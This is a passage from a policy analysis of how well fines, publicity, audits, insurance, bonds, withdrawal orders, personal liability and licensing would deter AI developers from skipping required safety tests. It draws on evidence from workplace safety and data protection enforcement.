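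The assessment has no control group, and the Council warns that the later cases may have been more serious. This can't easily explain the whole pattern, since a general rise in seriousness should have raised small companies' fines about as much as large ones'. The Council's other warning, about a change in magistrates' powers, is harder to dismiss. Until March 2015 magistrates could fine a company no more than £20,000, and all three medians in the "before" column are close to that figure. Lifting the limit would have allowed large companies' fines to rise further than small ones' even without a guideline. But magistrates could already impose unlimited fines for half of the earlier period, and the Crown Court, which sentences the worst cases, always could.

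National totals also suggest that fines began rising before the guideline took effect. A ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, gives a combined total of £56.3 million for 2014/15 and 2015/16. The consultancy WorkNest gives £38.8 million for 2015/16 alone, which leaves about £17.5 million for the year before. Fines therefore more than doubled in 2015/16, although the guideline took effect ten months into that year. They then rose by 80%, to £69.9 million. The guideline is probably the main reason why large companies now pay so much more than small ones, but it did not cause the whole increase.

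The Council also read Crown Court judges' sentencing remarks for 53 organisations, about half of them chosen because their fines were £500,000 or more. The judges cited mitigating factors in 94% of cases and aggravating factors in 28%. They mentioned stepping back to review the fine in only about half, which gives some support to the lawyers who complained that courts neglect the guideline's flexibility.

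### Fewer convictions

A larger fine deters more only if the chance of having to pay it does not fall. In Britain, convictions for safety breaches fell sharply. The conviction figures up to 2018/19 come from the British Safety Council's *HSE flags fall in convictions for safety breaches as concern*, and the fines for those years come from WorkNest and a later British Safety Council article. The remaining figures come from the law firm DWF, HSE and Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026). The conviction figures from 2019/20 onwards are estimates based on average fines or conviction rates.

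| Year | Convictions | Total fines | Fines per conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 | 672 | £38.8 million | £58,000 |
| 2016/17 | 570 | £69.9 million | £123,000 |
| 2017/18 | 493 | £71.6 million | £145,000 |
| 2018/19 | 361 | £54.5 million | £151,000 |
| 2019/20 | about 325 | £34.9 million | £107,000 |
| 2020/21 | about 185 | £26.9 million | £145,000 |
| 2024/25 | about 235 | over £33 million | about £140,000 |
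| 2025/26 | about 220 | £34.5 million | £157,000 |

The pandemic disrupted the courts in 2020/21, but the number of completed HSE prosecutions has not recovered since. There were 290 in 2021/22 and 216 in 2022/23, according to the British Safety Council's *Sentencing for health and safety offences*.

The average fine is now 2.7 times what it was in 2015/16, while convictions have fallen by two-thirds. In Becker's terms, the fine (F) rose and the chance of conviction (p) probably fell. The two changes roughly cancelled out, and total fines in 2025/26 were 11% lower than ten years earlier, even before allowing for inflation. The fall in convictions is only a rough guide to p, because nobody counts the breaches. For large companies, the expected penalty has probably still risen. If their typical fine went up 15-fold and their chance of conviction fell by two-thirds, their expected penalty is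 about five times what it was.

HSE offered two possible reasons for the fall up to 2018/19. It had an unusually large number of inspectors in training, and defence solicitors were raising challenges over the sentencing guidelines. If the second reason is right, higher fines made convictions harder to get. This is plausible because a company facing a £370,000 fine has more reason to fight than one facing £25,000. An AI developer facing a €1 billion fine would have far more reason, so a legislator who raises a cap should expect longer and more expensive cases.

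### Deaths and injuries

The official injury figures do not show whether the guideline made British workplaces safer. The 2018/19 figures are in HSE's *Health and safety at work* (2019), and the most recent are in HSE (2025) and Ingham's *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year* (2026).

| Great Britain | 2018/19 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers killed in accidents | 147 | 124 | 126 |
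| Non-fatal injuries, from a survey of workers | 581,000 | 680,000 | 688,000 |
| Non-fatal injuries, reported by employers | 69,208 | 59,219 | 58,298 |

Since 2018/19 the survey figure has risen by 18% and the employers' figure has fallen by 16%. The survey is the more complete measure, and HSE estimates that employers report only about half of the injuries they should. HSE considers the survey's injury rate for the three years to 2024/25 similar to the rate in 2018/19. The fall in employers' reports could mean fewer injuries or less reporting, and heavier fines give companies a reason to report less.

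Deaths are harder to hide, but they were falling long before courts linked fines to turnover. There were 495 in 1981 and 217 in 2005/06, according to HSE's *Latest annual work-related fatalities published*. By 2019 HSE was describing the death rate as broadly flat. The fall from 147 to 126 could also be due to chance. If the true average had stayed at 135 a year, the annual count would still be between about 112 and 158 in 19 years out of 20.

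To isolate the guideline's effect, a researcher would need a group of similar employers that it did not cover. Scottish employers are the obvious comparison group, because the guideline applies only in England and Wales, but Scotland has too few deaths to reveal a moderate effect. The pandemic, changes in the kinds of work people do and the fall in prosecutions also affected the British figures, so those figures do not show whether the guideline prevented any deaths.

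### Meta and the GDPR

The GDPR raised fines, since few European authorities could previously impose anything close to €20 million. There is less evidence about how it affected companies' conduct, and some of that evidence covers the period before the large fines began. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked how many outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 websites used. One week after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the number had fallen by 15% for visitors from the EU, but it had climbed back by the end of the year.

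The first large fine came only in January 2019, when France fined Google €50 million. Website owners may have taken the threat of fines seriously until they saw that it wasn't being carried out. They may instead have removed suppliers as a precaution and brought them back once they had arranged to ask visitors for consent. The study cannot show what would have happened if fines had come sooner.

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is a better example of how repeated fines affect a company. Between 2021 and 2024 the Irish authority fined it more than €2.8 billion, or roughly 0.6% of its revenue in those years. One of the fines, €390 million in January 2023, concerned advertising based on what people do on Meta's services. Meta had argued that its contract with users allowed this. After the fine, it changed its legal justification to its own "legitimate interests" and continued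 the advertising.

In July 2023 a Court of Justice ruling undermined the new justification, and that autumn European regulators banned Meta from relying on either justification. Meta then asked European users to either agree to the advertising or pay for a subscription. In 2025 the Commission fined Meta another €200 million over that choice under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms.

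Meta responded to each decision, mostly by changing as little as it could. Advertising brings in nearly all its revenue, and none of these fines came close to making the practice unprofitable. The ban seems to have changed Meta's conduct more than the €390 million fine did. Meta also appealed most of the large fines, which postponed payment. Its conduct is therefore evidence of how a company responds to fines that are large in cash terms, small relative to the gain and many years late. An AI developer might expect fines like these too.

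### Inspections chosen by lottery

Researchers can measure the effect of enforcement more reliably when companies are chosen for it at random. Most of the good studies look at inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American counterpart of HSE, and by its state equivalents. Inspectors who find a violation can issue a fine, so these studies measure the combined effect of detection and punishment.

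California chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for safety inspections. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) paired 409 inspected firms with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not recently visited, and compared the changes in both groups between 1996 and 2006. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, with no detectable loss of sales or jobs. CLEAR's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review for the US Department of Labor, rates this evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which California drew its random sample, so they chose the comparison firms themselves.

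The same team later studied a federal programme that chose workplaces for inspection by a true lottery. It covered 13,251 workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. Arnold Ventures, which supported the work, reports that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over the inspection year and the next three. For the workplaces that inspectors visited, the reduction was 4%. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result this strong about 7% of the time, so the finding is suggestive but falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that lost the lottery.

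Less rigorous studies tend to report larger effects. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury in inspected workplaces. But most of the studies were observational, their results varied enormously, and the plausible range for the average reduction is 3% to 43%. The lottery's 4% is probably the better guide to the effect of a routine inspection of a dangerous workplace.

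Schubert and colleagues cite studies in which high penalties made enforcement more effective and low ones did not. They warn against generalising from these findings, because inspectors may reserve fines for companies that ignored an earlier letter. One American study in their review linked lower death rates to inspections and advisory visits, but not to higher average penalties.

Research on corporate crime more broadly gives even less support to punishment alone. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies and sorted them into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Combinations consistently had a significant deterrent effect on companies. Of the single measures, only regulatory policy had a significant effect, and not consistently. The research organisation 3ie rates confidence in the review as "low", so it is weak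 evidence that fines fail. Its findings are consistent with the inspection studies, though, in which companies face more than a fine.

### When other companies hear about a fine

Those studies mostly measure what happens to the companies a regulator visits. Fines also have to influence companies that have not been caught, and the evidence that fines do this is stronger.

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examined water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. Inspections that ended without a fine had no detectable effect on the statewide rate, according to Johnson's summary in *Regulation by Shaming* (2017). Shimshack and Ward concluded that a fine works mainly by convincing other mills that the regulator is serious about enforcement.

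Matthew Johnson's research separates the effect of publicity from that of the fine itself. From 2009, OSHA issued a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. A company fined just above the cutoff had probably behaved much like one fined just below it, and paid nearly the same, but only the first appeared in the local newspaper. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres than they did after a fine just below the cutoff. By comparison, earlier research had found that inspecting a workplace reduced its own later violations by 28% to 48%.

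In the published version of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. His 2017 draft put the number at 40 or more. The size of the revision shows that the estimate depends heavily on the method, but with either number, publicity looks much less expensive than inspections.

Publicity worked only where somebody could act on it. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that nearby workplaces improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak, probably because workers needed a union's power to make use of the argument a press release gave them. Customers can have the same effect as unions. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy mentions a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

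### When a fine becomes a price

A fine can also make behaviour worse. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied parents who collected their children late from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for arriving at least ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled over the following weeks, and it stayed at the new level when the centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks. In the four centres that never had a fine, lateness hardly changed.

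The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. This explanation applies only partly to companies. A board whose lawyers already estimate the cost of non-compliance has less guilt for a fine to remove. But engineers and safety staff often follow rules because they believe in them, and an executive who can describe a skipped test as a $1 million expense may find it easier to overrule their objections.

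Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that fits companies better. Before the fine, parents did not know how the centre would react if they were often late, and it might have refused to keep their child. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was $3. Companies learn from a regulator's first fine in the same way. If the Commission fined a developer €5 million for a serious breach, every developer would learn that the risk was smaller than its lawyers had feared.

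The fine in the experiment was ten shekels, trivial beside a monthly fee of 1,400, so the result does not show that large fines backfire. Becker's condition predicts that a fine below the gain will not deter, but it does not predict that such a fine could do worse than no fine. Ten centres in one city are a small sample, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on large companies.

### Share prices and reputation

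People often respond to complaints about small fines by saying that the real punishment is the damage to a company's reputation. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy quotes Johnson as saying that company lawyers told a former head of OSHA their clients feared a press release more than the fine. This account is third-hand, but investors' reactions allow a better test.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied penalties that the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange imposed on listed companies between 2001 and 2011. Both bodies kept investigations secret until they had decided on the penalty, so the announcement was usually news to investors. The researchers measured how far each company's shares fell compared with the market, then subtracted the fine and any compensation the company had to pay. The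 remaining loss, which they treated as damage to the company's reputation, averaged nearly nine times the fine.

The losses appeared only when the company had wronged people it did business with, such as customers or investors. When the misconduct harmed outsiders, the share price did not fall, and if anything rose slightly. This makes commercial sense, because customers have a reason to leave a bank that cheated them, since they will expect it to cheat them again, but no such reason to leave one that failed to stop money laundering.

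Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that American companies lost market value when news of an environmental violation came out, but only about as much as the legal penalties would cost them. Investors seem to have expected the companies to keep their customers.

Data protection breaches mostly harm a company's own users, so some loss of reputation is likely. *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms* (Ford et al., 2023) found that share prices fell by about 1% on average in the three days after a fine became public. In most cases the loss in market value was far larger than the fine. However, the sample was small, and the largest fines do not always lower share prices. Meta's shares rose by about 1% on the day in May 2023 when Ireland announced a €1.2 billion fine against the company. The press had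 reported for days that a record penalty was coming, so investors had probably already allowed for it.

The four-week head start was worth about 0.045% of Anthropic's value, so a 4.5% chance of losing 1% of that value would be enough to cancel the gain, even without counting the fine. The earlier estimate for a breach exposed by an incident, 19.7%, is well above 4.5%, while the estimate for a quiet breach, 2.1%, is below it.

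But a skipped safety test may not cause such a loss. If the test would have shown that the model leaks customers' data or damages their files, customers are the victims and may well leave. If it would have shown that the model can help someone attack a power grid, most of the people at risk are not customers, and the British and American evidence suggests that investors would react to little more than the fine. Some customers might even prefer a model with fewer restrictions. Reputation therefore gives companies the least reason to prevent the dangers that most concern AI safety law. Multiplying a proposed AI fine by nine would also be a mistake, because the ratio is an average over cases in which many of the fines were small, and doubling a fine does not double the number of customers who leave.

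### From factories to AI developers

The workplace studies concern violations that cost little to correct. Fitting a guardrail takes a day, and the Californian firms reduced their injuries with no measurable loss of sales. A modest penalty and a modest chance of being caught can persuade a firm to fix such violations, and could probably persuade an AI developer to keep documentation or report incidents. None of the studies includes a company that would have lost hundreds of millions of dollars by obeying, and the closest case, Meta, kept its advertising.

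Only a handful of companies build the most powerful AI models, and all of them would study the Commission's first decision closely, whereas OSHA has to inform thousands of scattered employers. A single fine might therefore shift the whole industry's estimate of p, as it did among the paper mills. The gain from extra publicity would be smaller than Johnson's 73%, because developers would hear of the fine anyway.

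Few AI researchers belong to a union, but their skills are scarce, and a developer would find it hard to replace a safety team that resigned over a skipped test. This gives them some of the bargaining power that made press releases effective, though researchers who own shares have a reason not to use it. A factory worker who reads about an unguarded machine can demand a guard, but the people most at risk from a dangerous model usually have no bargaining power, because they are often neither employees nor customers of its maker.

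A company may also respond to a fine by moving its risky activity elsewhere. Schubert and colleagues describe an American study in which companies caught breaking safety rules in one state then committed fewer violations there and more in other states. The Commission's sole authority over general-purpose models prevents this within the EU. But a developer could still do its riskiest testing outside the EU, particularly if the courts decide that the AI Act does not cover models before their release.

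AI regulators will also find it much harder to learn whether their fines work. Britain has hundreds of thousands of injuries a year to count and still cannot tell what the guideline achieved. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year and skip a required test for one release in five, making an average of eight breaches a year. If a new fine cut the rate by a quarter, the average would fall to six, but chance alone would often move the count by two or three in either direction. The catastrophes that the tests are meant to prevent are too rare to count. A regulator could not use statistical comparisons to tell whether developers were complying, so it would have to check each release directly.

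The Commission will also have to set the size of its first fine before it has any such evidence. The evidence from paper mills suggests imposing one early, since companies respond to proof that a regulator will act. The evidence from day-care centres suggests that a small early fine could do harm, because developers would treat it as the going rate. But developers are also most likely to spend years in court fighting a fine large enough to avoid that.

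## What to add when a fine is too small

For a quiet breach by a developer with $50 billion of turnover, the largest fine the AI Act allows has an expected cost today of about $20 million. The four-week head start is worth $790 million. Legislators can narrow that gap by changing either side of the condition for deterrence:

p × F / (1 + r)^t + q × L ≥ G

Policymakers can raise the fine (F), make payment more likely (p) or make the company pay sooner (t). They can also take away the gain (G) or threaten a larger loss of another kind (L). If none of that is enough, they can punish the managers who make the decision, or require approval before a release.

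### A higher percentage

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers social media, search engines and similar services. If a company breaks the law, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

A 10% cap would let the Commission fine the developer $5 billion instead of $1.5 billion. If the developer paid after five years, the expected cost would be about $610 million for a breach that an incident exposes and $65 million for one that isn't exposed this way, both still below $790 million.

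A higher cap helps if the regulator calculates each fine as a share of the cap, as the European Data Protection Board's method does, because the starting amount of every fine then rises with it. But sceptics point out that regulators seldom impose fines close to the existing caps. One of Ofcom's first fines under the Online Safety Act, in October 2025, was £20,000 against the message board 4chan for ignoring requests for information.

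### A multiple of the gain

Australian competition law ties the maximum penalty to what the company gained. Reforms in 2022 set it at A$50 million or three times the benefit from the breach, whichever is greater. If the court cannot work out the benefit, it uses 30% of the company's turnover during the breach in place of the tripled benefit.

A fine of three times the value of the head start would be $2.4 billion, or 4.7% of turnover. Such a fine rises with the gain, but it deters only if the chance of paying is high enough. At three times the gain, it works if at least a third of offenders pay at once, or if at least 54% pay after five years. The estimated chance of paying for an exposed breach is 19.7%, so the fine would have to be about five times the gain, or about eight times if paid after five years.

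The gain is hard to measure, but Australian law has a good way to handle this. If the court cannot determine the gain, the maximum fine is based on 30% of turnover. The law counts only sales connected with Australia. If an AI law applied the 30% to worldwide turnover, the developer would face a maximum of $15 billion if the court could not determine its gain, and $2.4 billion if it could. The developer would then have a strong incentive to hand over its launch forecasts to help the court determine the gain.

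### Fines paid in shares

John Coffee proposed a solution to the deterrence trap in the 1981 article that described it. The company would pay its fine in new shares, which would go to a fund for crime victims.

For a quiet breach, the cash fine would have to be $37.6 billion, or 75% of turnover. If the company paid the same amount in shares, its existing owners would give up only about 2% of a company valued at $1.75 trillion, and the company would keep its cash for wages and computing. Turnover-linked fines are weak when a company's value is high relative to its turnover, but a penalty paid in shares avoids this problem because the shares rise in value with the company. Managers who own shares would lose in proportion to their holdings.

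Coffee's idea has had little influence on legislation, so there is no record to judge it by. A government holding shares in an AI developer might go easy on it. Making the shares non-voting and requiring the fund to sell them within a year or two would reduce that risk. The penalty would still fail to deter a start-up that is about to run out of money, because the start-up would keep most of any value it created by launching.

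### Rewards and bounties

Paying informants raises the chance that someone notices a breach. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. On a $1.5 billion fine, that would be $150 million to $450 million, enough to outweigh the loss on most employees' shares and the end of a career in the industry.

Such large rewards might tempt an employee to invent a breach, or to delay reporting a real one while it gets worse. The SEC pays only after a successful case, and it can reduce the reward if the informant delayed unreasonably. A regulator could also pay more to someone who reports a skipped test before the model's release, when there is still time to run it.

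The economist Robin Hanson has proposed fine-insured bounties. Each company would have to carry insurance that pays its fines, and whoever proved a breach would receive the fine as a bounty. Private investigators would look for offenders, and insurers would watch their clients to avoid paying. The closest existing law is the US False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and keep 15% to 30% of what they recover.

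Bounty hunters might harass companies over trivial mistakes, steal trade secrets or fabricate evidence. A law could limit bounties to serious breaches and make hunters pay the costs of cases they lose. But outsiders can't see when a company skips a test, so hunters would mostly have to buy information from employees. A regulator can get that information more simply by rewarding employees directly.

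### Audits

An audit can improve several stages of enforcement, because the auditor who discovers a missing test also collects the proof. Suppose auditors checked the test records for every release. They would notice every quiet breach, and the regulator would investigate all of them and might prove 90%. If the other stages stayed the same, the chance of paying a fine would rise from 2.1% to about 41%.

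| Change | Expected cost today of the maximum fine for a quiet breach |
|---|---|
| None | $20 million |
| 10% cap | $65 million |
| Audits | $380 million |
| Audits and a 10% cap | $1.27 billion |

Only the combination exceeds the $790 million gain. The assumptions about audits are optimistic, since a developer might falsify its records or never write the damaging ones.

The AI Act already allows something close to an audit. Under the European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, evaluators may get access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and to the computers that run it. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off logging so the company can't see what the evaluators try. But the Commission does not have to evaluate every model, and it would need to request the test records separately.

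Auditors often get their income from the companies they inspect, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The Commission avoids part of this problem by choosing its own experts, and it must consider any contracts they had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. So few people are qualified to test the most powerful models that a strict rule against past ties could leave the Commission with hardly anyone to appoint.

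### Insurance

A developer that must buy insurance starts paying premiums before any accident or investigation. The drawback is moral hazard, since an insured company has less to lose from an accident and may take less care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers do enough to overcome this. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

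Insurance can only improve safety where companies are already too careless, perhaps because they are judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they would owe), racing their rivals or run by overconfident founders. Trout sees the most room for improvement in catastrophes that harm people other than customers, since customers already punish a company whose product harms them.

The insurer must then have a reason to reduce the risk. Trout's review of other industries suggests that this is more likely when:

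- **A few large policies cover the risk.** Inspecting one big client costs less than inspecting hundreds of small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention.
- **The insurer specialises.** American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its prices to what it finds. A mutual, which its own customers own, tends to do even better.
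- **Insurers don't compete much.** If one pays to make a client safer, a rival can otherwise offer that client a lower price and take the benefit.
- **The client is liable even if it was careful.** Where liability depends on negligence, courts tend to compare a company with its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can then save money by keeping standards low.

In studies of pollution insurance, cover for small, frequent spills sometimes made companies more careless, but cover for disasters such as oil spills seems to have made them safer.

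Trout uses these conditions to compare two possible laws for AI.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses using their models | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small | Named catastrophes |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions for catastrophes | Allowed | Banned |
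| Insurers allowed | Any, including a developer's own subsidiary | Financially strong, independent insurers or a mutual |

Trout thinks the first law would change little. Insurers would exclude the worst risks or wait for claims before studying them, and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries that had no independence. The second law would force some institution to study catastrophic AI risk closely because its own money was at stake.

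Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell the second kind of policy. The insurers Trout spoke to might provide a few hundred million dollars of cover for a premium of 6% to 10% of that amount, but cover well above $500 million would be hard to find. Trout therefore suggests encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did, and threatening to make insurers share the risk if the developers don't.

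Only the part of the insurance premium that depends on safety gives a developer a reason to run a test. At a premium rate of 6% to 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A 25% discount for verified testing would then save the developer $30 million to $50 million a year, which is more than the expected fine for a quiet breach but far less than the value of a significant head start.

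Insurers may also be unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one, since there are few past claims to learn from. Trout replies that insurers can refuse cover unless the developer takes particular precautions, as cyber insurers do when they require multi-factor authentication. They can also charge by the scale of the business, which would discourage reckless expansion. But charging by scale wouldn't penalise a developer for skipping a test, so the power to refuse cover matters more than pricing.

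### Bonds

A bond is a sum that a company deposits in advance and forfeits if it breaks the rules. American coal mining companies post bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land. The collateral in Tan's double liability rule would work the same way.

A bond helps most against a company like Clearview, which has no assets within the regulator's reach. If the company had to deposit money before selling in Europe, the regulator could collect a fine that would otherwise be almost worthless. For a large developer with European assets, guaranteed collection would raise the chance of paying a fine after an exposed breach only from 19.7% to 20.7%.

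A bond costs honest companies money too. A developer that could earn 10% elsewhere but receives 4% on a $1.5 billion deposit would lose $90 million a year in returns. A bank guarantee would usually be cheaper, and the regulator could exempt companies with enough local assets.

Trout doubts that tying up a company's money would change how its leaders behave. If OpenAI and xAI each had to hold $20 billion in cash against accidents, Trout wouldn't expect their chief executives, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, to act very differently. This is only an intuition, but it agrees with the racing models, in which the prize for winning can be far larger than any sum a company might forfeit.

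### Orders to restrict or withdraw a model

A developer that breaks the rules to sell a model early gains nothing if it can't sell the model. Article 93 of the AI Act is meant to give the Commission this power over general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate":

- The provider must comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain duties such as keeping technical documentation.
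- The provider must reduce a risk, if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU.
- The provider must restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The first measure doesn't mention Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them. If a provider skips an evaluation, the Commission therefore has to evaluate the model and request a specific remedy, or restrict the model. A drafter could close this gap by adding Article 55 to the first measure.

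Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital that gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 market surveillance law. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission's procedural rules allow it to order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. A developer might challenge this power in court, because Article 101 of the Act required the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fines, and an order that stops sales arguably falls outside that description.

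### Six months without EU sales

This comparison of an order with a fine uses a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or $34 billion over six months at that rate. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), but the EU's share is not public. The table therefore shows three possible values for that share and assumes, as before, that half of revenue remains after computing costs.

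| EU share of revenue | Sales lost in six months | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 15% | $5.1 billion | $2.55 billion |
| 20% | $6.8 billion | $3.4 billion |

A company with $50 billion of turnover faces a maximum fine of $1.5 billion. If the EU provides more than about 9% of its revenue, losing EU sales for six months would cost it more than the fine. The lost profit also grows with current sales, whereas the fine depends on the previous year's sales.

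The threat of an order restricting the model could make up much of the shortfall in the fine. For an exposed breach, the expected fine has a present value of $183 million. With a 15% EU share, the $790 million head start would become unprofitable if the developer saw a 24% chance of a six-month ban. Such a chance is more plausible than a comparable chance of a large fine, because the Commission can restrict a model without completing every stage of a fining case.

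The calculation assumes that the developer loses all its EU sales. If the order covers only the newest model and older ones still earn half the profit, a six-month ban would cost the developer about $1.3 billion, and the required chance of a ban would double to 48%.

Withdrawing a model also hurts European businesses that have built it into their products, so the Commission may hesitate to order a withdrawal. It could start by ordering the developer to stop taking new customers or to switch off a dangerous feature, which would do less damage. These measures would also cost the developer less, but the developer would be more likely to expect the Commission to use them.

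Another weakness is that a withdrawal under Article 93 is a request, and the penalty for refusing it is a fine with the same 3% cap. In theory, a developer could ignore a request to withdraw a model for six months, keep $2.55 billion of profit and pay a $1.5 billion fine. But it would risk further fines, and its business customers would probably not want to keep using a model the Commission had asked it to withdraw. The Online Safety Act has a stronger backstop, because a court can order payment companies and internet providers to stop serving a website that defies Ofcom.

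No order can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and withdrawing a model from sale has little effect if the developer uses it only internally. The second limit could matter for the break-ins of summer 2026. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans think the break-ins might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. An order to delete the model would stop internal use too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures.

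### Personal liability

Section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act makes directors and managers guilty of their company's offence if they consented to it, connived at it or caused it by neglect. A court can imprison them for up to two years and ban them from running companies.

An individual gains much less from a breach than the company does. The head start raises the developer's value by 0.045%, so an executive with $1 billion of its shares gains about $450,000. At a 2.1% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to feel like a loss of about $21 million to deter that executive. Two years in prison and the end of a career might well feel that bad, even to someone so rich. A fine would have to be $37.6 billion to deter the company.

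Those figures leave out ambition and the fear of losing a race, and they probably overstate the chance of punishment. A prosecutor has to prove what a particular person knew or neglected, which is difficult when dozens of people took part in the decision. If the executives work in California, they may never appear before a European court.

The Online Safety Act makes the case easier to prove. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering an information request. If the company fails to answer or gives false information, the manager can face up to two years in prison, though having taken all reasonable steps is a defence. An AI law could similarly require a senior executive to certify before release that the developer had run every required test. To convict, a prosecutor would mainly need the certificate and the test records.

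Personal liability can also backfire. Companies may give the job that carries the liability to a junior scapegoat, and capable people may refuse to work in safety. The law should therefore hold liable whoever has the authority to delay the release. It should also forbid the company to reimburse personal fines. Managers may still avoid asking for written warnings, so the law should treat careless ignorance as neglect.

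### The case for prior approval

Under a permissioning regime, a developer would have to show a regulator that its model was safe enough before releasing it. The regulator would then only have to notice that a model was on sale without a licence, rather than discover that a test was missing. Rivals and customers could also spot an unlicensed model.

In 1984, Steven Shavell compared liability, which makes companies pay for harm, with regulating their safety in advance. Regulation is favoured by the fact that a company may be unable to pay for the harm or may escape being sued. Liability has the advantages that companies usually know more than regulators about their own risks and that courts have to deal only with cases in which harm occurs. A fine for a skipped test falls between the two, because it doesn't depend on harm but still comes after the company has decided to skip the test.

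Both of Shavell's arguments for regulation apply strongly to a model that could cause a catastrophe, since its developer could not pay for the damage and would probably escape a fine for a hard-to-detect breach. Nor could any payment undo the deaths. A developer that faces only a fine can release the model while experts are still arguing about the risk. If it needs a licence first, it has to wait, which gives it a commercial reason to produce the evidence that would settle the argument.

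A licensing requirement also stops companies from gaining a head start on rivals by skipping the test, since no company it covers can sell before passing. It does not restrain developers outside the jurisdiction, and the regulator would still need a serious penalty for companies that falsify their evidence.

### The case against prior approval

Approval delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. Suppose it delayed 40 releases a year by four weeks each, and each delay cost developers and users $260 million. The total would be $10.4 billion a year. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, approval would be worth that price only if it cut the annual chance of disaster by more than about one percentage point. Nobody can estimate that reduction with any confidence, and much of the disagreement about licensing is over how large it would be.

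The regulator may also know too little to judge. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues against a central AI regulator partly because an agency that understands less than the companies it oversees tends to defer to them. Government bodies are slow to adopt new technology, and legislators may not fund them properly even when both political parties support their work. Ball gives the example of the American bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips and still relies on outdated computer systems.

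A shortage of expertise weakens fines too, since the Commission has to understand a test before it can prove that omitting it was unlawful. Under an approval system, the developer at least has to supply the evidence. Ball accepts that the British and American AI safety institutes have recruited capable experts, so the problem can be solved.

Ball also argues that licensing each version of a model would be unworkable because developers change their models almost weekly. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model. Under a licensing law, a regulator could similarly approve a developer's safety procedures and require new consent only for a major increase in capability, much as ONR sets hold points at nuclear sites.

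Licences could also protect established companies from competition. A $50 million application would cost the developer in these examples 0.1% of its turnover, but it would cost a start-up with $10 million of sales five times its turnover. Exempting less capable models would spare most start-ups, but not one that builds a powerful model before it has many customers. Ball notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. He worries more that doctors, lawyers and other professionals could press a central regulator to hold back AI products that threaten their work.

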